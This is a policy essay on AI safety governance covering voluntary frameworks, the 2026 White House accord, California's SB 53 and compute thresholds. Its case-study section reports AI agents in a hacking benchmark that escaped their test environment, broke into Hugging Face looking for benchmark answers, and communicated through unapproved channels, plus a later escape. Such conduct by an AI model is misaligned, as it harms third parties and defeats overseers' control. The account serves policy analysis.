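*The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, by Wildeford, argues more broadly for starting with voluntary commitments. Airlines adopted safety practices and technical standards voluntarily before regulators turned many of them into law, and by then there was evidence about which ones worked. On this view, frequent changes to a framework are a sign that it is working as intended. The argument depends on companies making those changes because of what they have learned, and some of the changes could have another explanation.

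### Changes that suited the company

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, the safeguards it required for models that could help people with basic training make biological or chemical weapons. Previously, the only insiders the standard didn't require protection against were highly sophisticated ones working for a foreign state. The revision excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider a state had compromised. Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3.

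Anthropic justified the change by arguing that the weapons danger came mainly from many users getting around a model's safeguards, and much less from the few employees who might be able to steal it. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, objected that the company had weakened the standard just before it had to meet it. Both could be right. Anthropic's reasoning is plausible given its premises, but nobody outside the company could test it before the change took effect.

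OpenAI's April 2025 revision raised a similar dispute. The beta version had tracked persuasion as a category of severe risk. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) kept three categories and dropped persuasion, which OpenAI said did not meet its definition of severe harm. thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing because the beta's top level for persuasion described a model that could talk almost anyone into acting on a belief.

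Five months later Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework. In May 2026 OpenAI also brought the category back, as one of four risk areas in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI (2026) wrote that document to show how its practices align with legal requirements, including the EU's Code of Practice, which requires companies to assess the risk of harmful manipulation. The company could not leave the category out of a document written for regulators as easily as it had dropped it from its own framework.

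Neither case proves that commercial pressure drove the change. Google's history outside frontier safety is more direct evidence that such pressure can lead a company to drop a commitment. In 2018, after employees protested, Google promised not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. Wildeford recounts that Google removed the promise in 2025, citing competition and a complex geopolitical landscape.

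### The end of the pledge to pause

Anthropic made its most consequential revision on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept risks below acceptable levels. Version 3.0 replaced that with a list of what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do and a list of stronger measures it thinks the whole industry needs. Anthropic writes of the stronger measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

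When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) said it had learned a great deal about the policy's benefits and shortcomings over more than two years. The main reason for the change, set out in the policy itself, is a collective action problem. The total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the company that stopped can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

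Critics agreed that the problem was real but disliked Anthropic's solution. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, told *Time* that without fixed limits, the danger might build up gradually, with no single moment that would raise an alarm. Anthropic also made the decision itself. With its board's approval, it responded to competitive pressure by withdrawing a pledge meant to withstand that pressure.

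Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met the automated-research threshold. It reached this finding even though the new policy had narrowed the threshold's wording in July. It based the decision on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

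Version 2.2 had a similar threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Anthropic pledged not to train or deploy a model past it until the required safeguards were ready. Version 3.4 instead requires Anthropic to pursue ambitious security research, log all critical work on AI development, test its models for dangerous tendencies and publish the results, subject to outside review. It also recommends a stricter standard for the industry, which Anthropic does not promise to meet itself. Under that standard, companies would need a strong argument that even hackers backed by leading states could not steal a model, or use one, to cause a catastrophe.

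It is unclear which duties the November finding triggered. The strictest ones apply to a "highly capable" model, one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold, but the finding was about the company's expected progress. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes such judgment calls. When a policy requires strong arguments instead of listed controls, a company can also change its own requirements by reinterpreting the same words, without adding an entry to the change log.

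Later that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the start of pre-training, the first and largest stage of building its next model, from November to January, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would use the extra time, at least six weeks, to protect the model from theft and raise alignment standards. Anthropic was therefore still willing to pause after dropping the pledge. Exame's *Do fim do mundo ao próximo Claude* (2026) reports that Amodei had promised not to yield to commercial pressure at the company's stock market listing on 19 November. Under the current policy, Anthropic decides when to pause and for how long.

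### When a competitor does less

Anthropic's policy allowed exceptions long before version 3.0. The 2023 policy allowed the company to loosen its rules in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless race by a rogue state, after consulting governments. From October 2024, a footnote also allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic's models would then add little to the total risk. Anthropic would have to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to act. Version 3.0 made this exception the general rule.

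Anthropic's remaining promises depend on its competitors. If it has clear evidence that nobody else will soon match a highly capable model of its own, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good overall. The most likely situation is between these two, with several companies close together in capability and at least one of them careless. In that case, Anthropic promises only that it "would strongly consider pausing". If a comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report. The trust can therefore veto that decision, although it has no veto over the policy itself.

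OpenAI's version, in its April 2025 framework, lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. AI News highlighted the provision in *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*. To make such an adjustment, OpenAI must confirm that the rival has done this, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

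These conditions have some value, especially the public announcement, but OpenAI judges whether it has met them. The last one also ties the lowest permissible standard to the least careful company. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 8 on some scale and a rival releases a comparable model with safeguards at 3. OpenAI could drop to 4 and still have the stronger safeguards, so only its own assessment of overall risk would prevent the drop. ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, judged the new version clearly better than the old one but complained that it was not "much of a commitment" because it did not specify how confident the company must be that a safeguard works.

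Google DeepMind attached a similar qualification to the second version of its framework. It described some measures as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them too. If three companies each wait for the others, all three can end up with weak safeguards that none would have chosen.

Amodei thinks competition can also lead companies to adopt stronger safety practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had persuaded them. After a few such conversations, he writes, rivals become much more interested in copying the practice. His evidence is his own experience, and as Anthropic's chief executive he has an interest in the conclusion. The mechanism is believable for practices that attract staff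 at modest cost, but less so for a long delay to a company's main product. He also proposes legislation with mandatory testing and limits on the speed of development, which suggests he does not expect competition for talent to be enough.

### A promise made to the president

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the executives' companies made a promise to the government as well as to the public. The executives were from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign.

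The one-page accord sets out four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and deployment for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and makes sure the models do not break into computer systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and sees that problems are fixed. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards.

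Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes its headline terms as including "police yourselves". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it establishes no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own. Amodei says the accord advocates steps like his invitation to evaluators who are supposed to have employee-like access at Anthropic. The text is less demanding, since a signatory could comply by hiring an auditor for a limited annual check.

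The accord also does little to stop a company from weakening its framework. Auditors assess whether controls are "operating as intended", according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, but the company decides what the controls are intended to do. If the accord had been in force, Anthropic could still have replaced its pledge to pause, as it did seven months before the accord, and the auditors would then have checked its controls against the new version.

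Companies still have other reasons to keep such promises. The accord mentions that its measures could become law, and a company that ignores it makes that more likely. Wildeford argues that this threat works only while governments and the public are paying attention. Companies that misdescribe their safeguards to customers or investors can also face legal action for deception. That risk grew for Anthropic when it sold shares to the public, and it included its November finding about the research threshold in a filing to the securities regulator. But a company can weaken its policy without being deceptive if it describes the weaker policy accurately.

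Negligence law could reach even developers that have signed nothing. Wildeford cites work by Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung on how courts might treat harm from frontier models. Courts often judge whether a company took reasonable care by looking at what others in its industry do. If most leading developers hire outside auditors, one that does not may have trouble defending itself after an accident. The comparison can also help a careless company, because when most developers loosen the same safeguard, an injured person has a harder time showing that any one of them fell below the standard.

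## A test case: California's law and the AI intrusions of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got past its safeguards, escaped from a closed environment, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report what the agents had done. Both OpenAI and the state have been revising their rules since then.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well agents find and exploit software flaws. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face's investigators believe the agents guessed that Hugging Face might host the benchmark's solutions and went looking for them instead of solving the task. The investigators recovered records of about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July. Two flaws in Hugging Face's dataset software exposed credentials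 and let the agents run their own code. The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that seemed to be linked to cybersecurity benchmarks.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that Anthropic and Meta reported similar escapes within days.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

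SB 53's reporting deadline of 15 days from discovery applies only to a "critical safety incident". The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results. The agents took datasets and credentials, and there were no reports of injuries.
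2. Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk". The definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, which describes July well. But the risk must also be of more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. On the natural reading, such a risk has not materialized until harm on that scale occurs.
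3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury. OpenAI lost control, but again without any reported injury.
4. A frontier model uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

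CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* describes the law as covering only deaths, injuries and materialized catastrophic risks. That omits the deception clause, which requires no injury and fits the July intrusions most closely. In a statement quoted in Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), OpenAI wrote that agents can now "work around technical controls, collaborate through unapproved channels". A hidden channel looks like a way to subvert monitoring. The clause's exception for evaluations may not apply, because ExploitGym tests hacking skill rather than trying to elicit deception of the developer.

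There are two good arguments that the intrusion did not meet the law's reporting threshold. Escaping through a technical flaw is not obviously deception. And a search for benchmark answers that ended in five datasets is weak evidence of a greater risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar losses, although the same skills could be used for worse ends. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state also said the threshold was not met.

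The intrusion fell outside SB 53's definition because the definition requires more harm than the intrusion caused. The fact that the models were unreleased did not exclude it. The law's incident form includes a question about whether the event involved internal use, and large developers must send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in using their own models internally.

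If the deception clause had applied, OpenAI's report would have been due by 5 August at the latest. By then the public already knew the main facts, and the report would have been exempt from the state's public records law. Mandatory reporting matters more for incidents that no victim discovers. In a complaint against OpenAI, the attorney general alleges, but has not proven, that the company had publicly reported 27 loss-of-control incidents but told investigators of more than 80. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymized summaries every year, but only of critical safety incidents, so the first one need not cover the Hugging Face intrusion.

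### The company's response and the state's

The table counts days from OpenAI's disclosure.

| Date | Day | OpenAI | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July 2026 | 0 | Discloses its agents' role | |
| 18 August | 28 | Has added controls; announces a rewrite of its Preparedness Framework | |
| 21 August | 31 | Asks the state to amend SB 53 | |
| 26 August | 36 | Publishes an account of the intrusion and its new controls | |
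| 31 August | 41 | | Last day to pass most bills |
| 18 September | 59 | | Governor orders recommendations |
| 20 September | 61 | Another agent escapes, during a training run | |
| 18 November | 120 | | Governor releases the recommendations |
| 30 November | 132 | | Two-year session ends; unfinished bills die |
| 7 December | 139 | | First day for new bills |
| 4 January 2027 | 167 | | Legislature returns from recess; new governor takes office |

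OpenAI could add new controls before revising any document. These included more isolated test environments, restricted internet access, tighter protection of model weights and more monitoring. Its July failure had as much to do with practice as with the wording of its framework, since the main model involved was an internal one running with reduced safeguards. California's government could not act as quickly, because it needed a new law to make such incidents reportable.

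OpenAI announced a rewrite on day 28, but its commitments stay the same until it adopts a new text, and it is unclear whether it has done so. SB 53 sets no deadline for finishing a rewrite. It requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year, and the 30-day limit for publishing a material change starts only when the company makes the change. The state's nearest equivalent to OpenAI's announcement is the governor's order of 18 September, on day 59.

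The quick response did not solve the problem. According to the state's complaint, the agent that escaped on 20 September reached an outside chatbot after OpenAI had introduced what it called security hardening. OpenAI noticed within minutes, but the training run did not stop automatically and continued for two more hours before staff intervened.

### What OpenAI asked for

Constantin reports that OpenAI was the first major AI lab to call for changes to SB 53, a law it had once opposed. OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity protections throughout development. OpenAI defined a serious incident as conduct that could get past another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

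That definition closely fits the Hugging Face intrusion. It might not cover the escape of 20 September, because using an outside chatbot does not necessarily expose anyone's confidential information. In his order, Governor Newsom asked for broader reporting, covering "a range of loss-of-control incidents". A company that proposes a rule after its own accident has a reason to write one that covers little beyond that accident. OpenAI's version would still have improved on the existing law.

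The request also came late, ten days before 31 August, after which California's constitution allows the legislature to pass few bills in an even-numbered year. Legislators sometimes replace the text of a bill already close to a final vote, so an amendment adding one new kind of incident was still possible. But the final text has to be public for 72 hours before a vote, and the sponsors would have needed to settle the definition almost immediately.

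### What the November report would change

Newsom gave his agencies until 16 November to recommend changes to the law. The Government Operations Agency consulted the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts and produced an 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) and a CalMatters article published the same day summarize the report's proposals, which go far beyond incident reporting.

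| Subject | SB 53 now | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting critical safety incidents | 15 days from discovery | 48 hours |
| Reportable incidents | Four kinds, three of which require actual harm | A wider range |
| Safety standards | Each large developer writes its own framework | The state sets a baseline for every company |
| Outside testing | Developers describe their use of third parties | Mandatory independent testing during training, development and deployment |
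| Automated AI research | Developers send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Developers disclose the computing they use for it, and the state can limit it |
| Whistleblower protection | Certain employees | Contractors and former employees too |

The report would also give the state an emergency power to shut down dangerous models.

Cutting the reporting window to 48 hours would make California's deadline shorter than New York's 72 hours. That change alone would have made no difference in July, because the deadline applies only to events that count as critical safety incidents. The wider definition of those incidents addresses this gap.

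Some of the proposals address weaknesses that the intrusion did not expose. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs that hire them. The report suggests that the state license auditors and consider assigning them to companies. Auditors would also have to give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. California had already enacted two laws in 2026 on registering auditors and setting standards for them, but neither requires developers to use an auditor.

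The extra time therefore produced a more thorough plan than OpenAI's August request, but it also tied a fairly simple fix, the new incident definition, to proposals that will be harder to pass. One of these, the power to limit automated AI research, is already in dispute. The report recommends having the power but not using it immediately, while AI Special Session's campaign page *Newsom* calls for an immediate cap. Legislators could pass the incident definition separately if the larger package stalls.

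### Calendar and politics

On 17 September Newsom raised the possibility of a special session, which a governor can call after the regular deadline, but he did not call one. His order the next day gave the agencies 59 days, so their recommendations were due only two weeks before the legislature's term ended. In late November, when the outgoing legislature had a week left, he said his administration had drafted legislation and that he wanted it passed within 30 days, before he left office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*).

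KALW's *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office* (2026) reports that Newsom said he was ready to call a special session if legislative leaders were willing. Without one, he expected the new laws to come "five, six months later", which would be around June 2027, more than ten months after OpenAI's disclosure.

The new legislature meets for about two hours on 7 December to organize itself, then recesses until 4 January, the day Governor-elect Xavier Becerra takes office, as the legislative expert Chris Micheli explained in KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026). If an intrusion happened in January 2027, at the start of the two-year session, legislators could begin work on a bill that month. The same statute can therefore take much longer to amend in some months than in others.

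But the calendar explains only part of the delay. Legislators still had 41 days before the August deadline, and a special session was possible for most of the following three months. During that time the main players largely agreed on the direction of change. The governor who had vetoed a stricter law in 2024 now wanted one, his successor supported him, and OpenAI had asked for at least a modest expansion. In Tsebelis's terms, the incident had moved the veto players closer together. Someone still had to settle the text and find time for it in the legislature's schedule.

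On 1 December Newsom said he would issue an executive order the following week so that agencies could start preparing to implement the new laws before they pass, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws*. He said four lawmakers, whom he did not name, had drafted bills based on the report. Senator Josh Becker has proposed a bill on the pace of AI development, and Senator Jerry McNerney has proposed safety standards and mandatory evaluations. SB 53's author, Scott Wiener, is leaving for Congress. Becerra called the report "a starting point that I will build on".

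A bill may not take effect until months after it passes. Under the state constitution, laws passed in a special session normally take effect on the 91st day after the session ends, although Newsom said they could take effect immediately. An ordinary bill passed in the spring of 2027 would take effect on 1 January 2028, 529 days after OpenAI's disclosure. Legislators can avoid both delays by passing an urgency bill, which requires a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

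### Outdated or narrow from the start

SB 53 had been in force for 189 days when the recorded activity began on 9 July. The law's text suggests that legislators had foreseen this kind of event, so the case does not prove that AI had advanced beyond what the law anticipated. The legislature's findings in 2025 listed AI-enabled hacking and loss of control among the dangers, and the law's definitions include both. Legislators decided that such an event would be reportable only if it caused enough harm or met the conditions of the deception clause.

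This was easy to miss when Newsom signed the law. Jacobs's *California becomes first state to require AI companies to disclose safety protocols* listed autonomous cyberattacks among the incidents companies would have to report, but did not mention the harm the law required for a report.

The law was narrow because of a compromise. SB 1047, Wiener's vetoed bill of 2024, would have required outside audits and the ability to shut models down. A July 2025 analysis from the California State Assembly noted that SB 53 only required developers to disclose whether they could shut down a model in an emergency. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that tech industry lobbying had weakened the bill. Newsom had written in his 2024 veto message that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action", but the law he signed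 a year later did not require developers to report most incidents until someone had been hurt.

Pho reports that Wiener now says Newsom should have signed the original bill, SB 1047. He has a good case on incident reporting. The bill defined a safety incident as an event that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm in certain ways, including a model acting autonomously without a user's request or a critical failure of its controls. Developers would have had 72 hours to report it. The Hugging Face intrusion would probably have qualified, though OpenAI could still have disputed how much it increased the risk.

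Wiener was more positive about SB 53 before the intrusion. In February 2026 he said it would make a good national standard and that it was too soon to judge its effectiveness, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). He also has an interest in vindicating his first bill, SB 1047, which included much more than incident reporting. Newsom's objection that SB 1047 could hold back innovation applied to the whole package. One event that the narrower law missed does not show that every part of the broader one would have done more good than harm.

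There is a weaker argument that SB 53 had become outdated. In 2025, legislators might reasonably have thought that the state would learn little from an escape without injuries. By July 2026, agents could spend days breaking into another company's systems with no human directing them, and a near miss had become much better evidence of what a worse incident might look like. The law's description of the danger was still accurate, but its harm threshold was harder to defend.

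A faster way to update the law would help with that kind of change. It would do less about a threshold that legislators set high on purpose, unless whoever controlled the updates wanted to lower it. SB 53's own review process would not have closed the gap. The Department of Technology's yearly recommendations must cover the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but they need not cover the definition of "critical safety incident".

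## How legal requirements become outdated

SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident was narrow from the start. Other requirements work at first and stop working later. Laws often regulate something measurable instead of the danger itself, and the measurement can stop tracking the danger. A definition can miss new forms of the technology, and a law can keep requiring a method after a better one exists. A rule meant for a few products can come to cover hundreds. Compute thresholds can have several of these problems at once.

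### Why lawmakers chose training computation

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives a detailed case for using training computation as the measure. Models trained with more computation tend to predict their data better, a pattern known as a scaling law, and better prediction tends to bring greater practical ability. Developers can know the total computation before training begins, and companies that rent out computing can check it without seeing how the model works. A developer that cuts computation to escape the law will usually get a weaker model, but it could deliberately lower a test score without weakening the model much.

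The measure also reflects cost. An Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, can perform at most about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week, so 10^26 operations would take at least 10,000 of them a year. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting enough computing power for such a run costs about $70 million, ten times as much as for a run of 10^25 operations. Few universities or startups can spend that much.

The EU wanted its threshold to cover existing models such as GPT-4, which Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates took 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train. President Biden's order used a threshold of 10^26 operations, which was aimed at future models. As of July 2024, nobody had officially reported a model above that threshold.

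Even supporters of the measure expected it to become outdated. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an early argument for regulating AI through computing power, warned that progress in hardware and software would gradually make many such policies less effective. Heim and Koessler call training computation a "very crude proxy for risk" because it only loosely predicts capability, which only loosely predicts harm.

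### Capable models below the threshold

Researchers keep finding ways to train models with less computation. If the amount needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a capability that needed 10^26 operations at the start needs about 3.3 × 10^25 after one year and 1.1 × 10^25 after two. A state law with a fixed threshold of 10^26 would already exempt models as capable as the ones it was written to cover. About a month later, the amount needed would fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25 too.

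The threefold rate is close to the estimate in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024), which found that the computation needed halved about every eight months. Other estimates are slower. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* uses a doubling of efficiency every 16 months. At that rate, the computation needed for the same capability would still be about 3.5 × 10^25 operations after two years, and would take more than four years to fall below the EU's threshold.

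A model can also perform better after training if it uses more computation on each task, for example by reasoning at length or comparing many attempts. The thresholds count the computation used to train a model to reason this way, but not the computation it uses to answer people's questions. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, suggests a rule of thumb that ten times more computation per task is worth about five times more training computation. A model trained with 10^24 operations is well below both thresholds. By this rule, if it used 10,000 times the usual computation per task, it would perform like a model trained with roughly 10^27 operations, which is above both.

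Ord's example is extreme. Many techniques stop helping after a certain point, and the gains are largest on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. But finding software flaws is also such a task, because a computer can test whether an attack works. A model below the threshold could therefore become dangerous at hacking long before it became dangerous in general.

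Legislators could count the computation used per task toward the threshold, but the law would then depend on how people use a model, which the developer cannot know before training. Ord suggests a second, lower threshold for models trained to benefit from heavy computation per task, but admits that this would be more complicated and less clear-cut.

Distillation causes a similar problem. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the small model acquires much of the large one's ability for far less computation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that this could keep capable models below regulatory thresholds. EU lawmakers partly anticipated this in a recital to the AI Act, which counts the computation used to generate synthetic training data. That could include some of the large model's computation.

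### More models above the threshold

More and more ordinary models will exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, though some dangerous ones may fall below it. Training computation for leading models has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, and computing keeps getting cheaper. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimated were trained with at least 10^25 operations, and another 22 that might have been. It put only two of the 33 above 10^26, including xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26, which is 46 times the EU's threshold.

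In July 2026, Mondaq still reported that "only a handful" of models had been trained with more than 10^26 operations. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected how quickly the number of such models would grow under three sets of assumptions about investment and the number of developers.

| Scenario | Notable models above 10^26 by 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
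| Conservative | About 10 | 61 |
| Median | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | About 80 | 528 |

A handful of models in mid-2026 looks closer to the conservative scenario, but outsiders have to estimate the training computation of many models because developers often don't publish it. Epoch AI's estimates from test scores were off by a factor of 2.2 on average for models whose true figure was known. Its projections also leave out obscure models and don't count new versions built on the same training run.

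*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that by the end of 2028, between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP of training compute, and between 45 and 148 will exceed 10^26. It also analyzes a moving threshold that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far. The number of models covered each year stays fairly stable under this threshold.

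The EU has the more urgent problem because its threshold is lower. The AI Act defines the capabilities it targets as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. A model at GPT-4's level met that description in 2023 and no longer does, but it is still above the 10^25 threshold. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens more models would probably pass the threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so.

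No single threshold can keep covering both the same capability and the same number of models, because the growing number of models is a reason to raise it and better efficiency is a reason to lower it. If a state followed the threefold example and cut its threshold to 1.1 × 10^25 after two years, it would keep covering the same capability but would add dozens of models, some from much smaller companies. If it raised the threshold to keep the number of models small, it would exempt models more capable than those it originally covered.

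A second criterion can help, but it also becomes outdated. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a 2026 note in the *Washington University Law Review*, cites a projection that the cost of a training run of that size would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029. Since a model had to meet both criteria, cheaper computing would have steadily narrowed the law's coverage. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the operations threshold but not lowered the dollar threshold.

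The three state laws assign the main duties based on the developer's revenue instead, so the number of companies with those duties should grow more slowly than the number of models. But a small company that trains a dangerous model efficiently will have few duties even if the model is above the compute threshold.

### Definitions that miss new forms

Even an updated threshold can apply to the wrong thing. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, points out that the EU's systemic-risk duties apply to "models". That was a reasonable choice when lawmakers drafted the act, but much of the danger may now come from systems and agents, which combine a model with software tools and memory. Two companies can use the same model to build products that differ greatly in how dangerous they are. Through its Code of Practice, the EU is trying to close this gap by interpreting the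 act, which is easier than amending it.

Specialized models create another gap. Biden's order had a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. The three states copied the order's general threshold but not this one. They may have been right to leave it out. Heim and Koessler doubt that computation predicts danger well in biology, where the quality of data matters more. A threshold might also be impractical because so many people could afford such a model. But a specialized biology model that turned out to be dangerous would probably need far less computation than the general threshold of 10^26 operations.

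### The case for a first filter

The computer scientist Sara Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, called fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Heim and Koessler reply that this criticism misunderstands what thresholds are for. Thresholds should be used only to select models for a closer look, through notification, testing and risk assessment. The test results should then determine which safeguards the developer needs. EU law already works this way for online platforms, which must assess their risks to society once they have 45 million monthly users.

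The alternatives are worse at this first step. Capability tests track danger more closely, but they come too late, and experts disagree about which tests are adequate. The EU's Joint Research Centre has proposed counting a model's users, according to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*. A user count could identify widely used models, but developers don't know it before release, and a model stolen by a hostile group could be dangerous with hardly any users.

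Their reply works well against the complaint that thresholds cover too many models. An unnecessary test costs a company some money and adds paperwork, and the EU lets a provider argue that its model poses no systemic risk even if it is above the 10^25 threshold. The reply works less well for dangerous models below the threshold, because the filter excludes them from closer review. The European Commission can still designate such a model as posing systemic risk, but California has no equivalent power, so an outdated threshold does more damage there.

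A threshold that misses smaller models can still give useful warning. New dangers usually appear first in the largest models, where they are hardest to predict. If testing shows that a model trained with 10^27 operations can help make a weapon, regulators learn that smaller models may be able to do so within a few years. They have to act before those smaller models arrive.

### What keeps an outdated rule alive

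Lock-in occurs when a requirement persists after the reasons for it have gone, because changing it is costly or blocked. The gridlock interval explains how opponents can block a change, but not why they want to. Often, they benefit from the outdated rule.

One reason outdated rules stay in place is that companies have already spent money to comply with them. Suppose a company spent $20 million on a compliance system that costs $1 million a year to run. Repeal would save the company only the $1 million a year, while a new competitor would also avoid the $20 million. The established company may then prefer to keep a rule it opposed before building the system. A replacement rule is even less attractive to it if that rule requires a new system.

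Other firms make money from the rule. Illinois's audit requirement will create a market for AI auditors, who will know more than most legislators about how audits work and will have a financial interest in keeping them. Their advice may still be sound, since people who apply a rule every day are often the first to notice its faults.

A rule becomes harder to change once several jurisdictions have copied it, because each has a reason to wait for the others. The three state laws still use the 10^26 figure from Biden's order, which is no longer in force. Mondaq's briefing advises companies to build a single compliance program for all three. The first state to change its number would complicate that program, and companies would object even if the new number were better. Reason Foundation expects California's threshold to need repeated updates, but also wants states to keep their definitions aligned.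 States could do both only if they acted together or followed a shared outside standard.

The AI laws are too new to show whether their thresholds are locked in, so older rules are better evidence of how lock-in works.

### The Delaney Clause

The Delaney Clause, which Congress added to US food law in 1958, bars any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, however small the risk. It also applied to some pesticide residues in processed food because they counted as additives.

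The rule became much stricter even though its wording stayed the same. Richard Merrill, a former chief counsel of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), described how this happened in the *Yale Journal on Regulation* in 1988. Chemists learned to detect far smaller traces of a substance, and animal tests identified many more substances as carcinogens. The ban had once applied to a few obvious hazards, but it began to cover amounts that hardly anyone considered dangerous.

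Regulators tried to interpret the Delaney Clause less strictly, but the courts stopped them. The FDA wanted to approve two dyes under the matching clause for colorings. It estimated the lifetime risk of cancer at no more than one in 9 million for one dye and one in 19 billion for the other. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), a federal appeals court ruled that the colorings clause allowed no exception, even for risks that small. The same year, a National Research Council report, *Regulating Pesticides in Food*, warned that the Delaney Clause could keep newer and safer pesticides off the market while older ones stayed in use.

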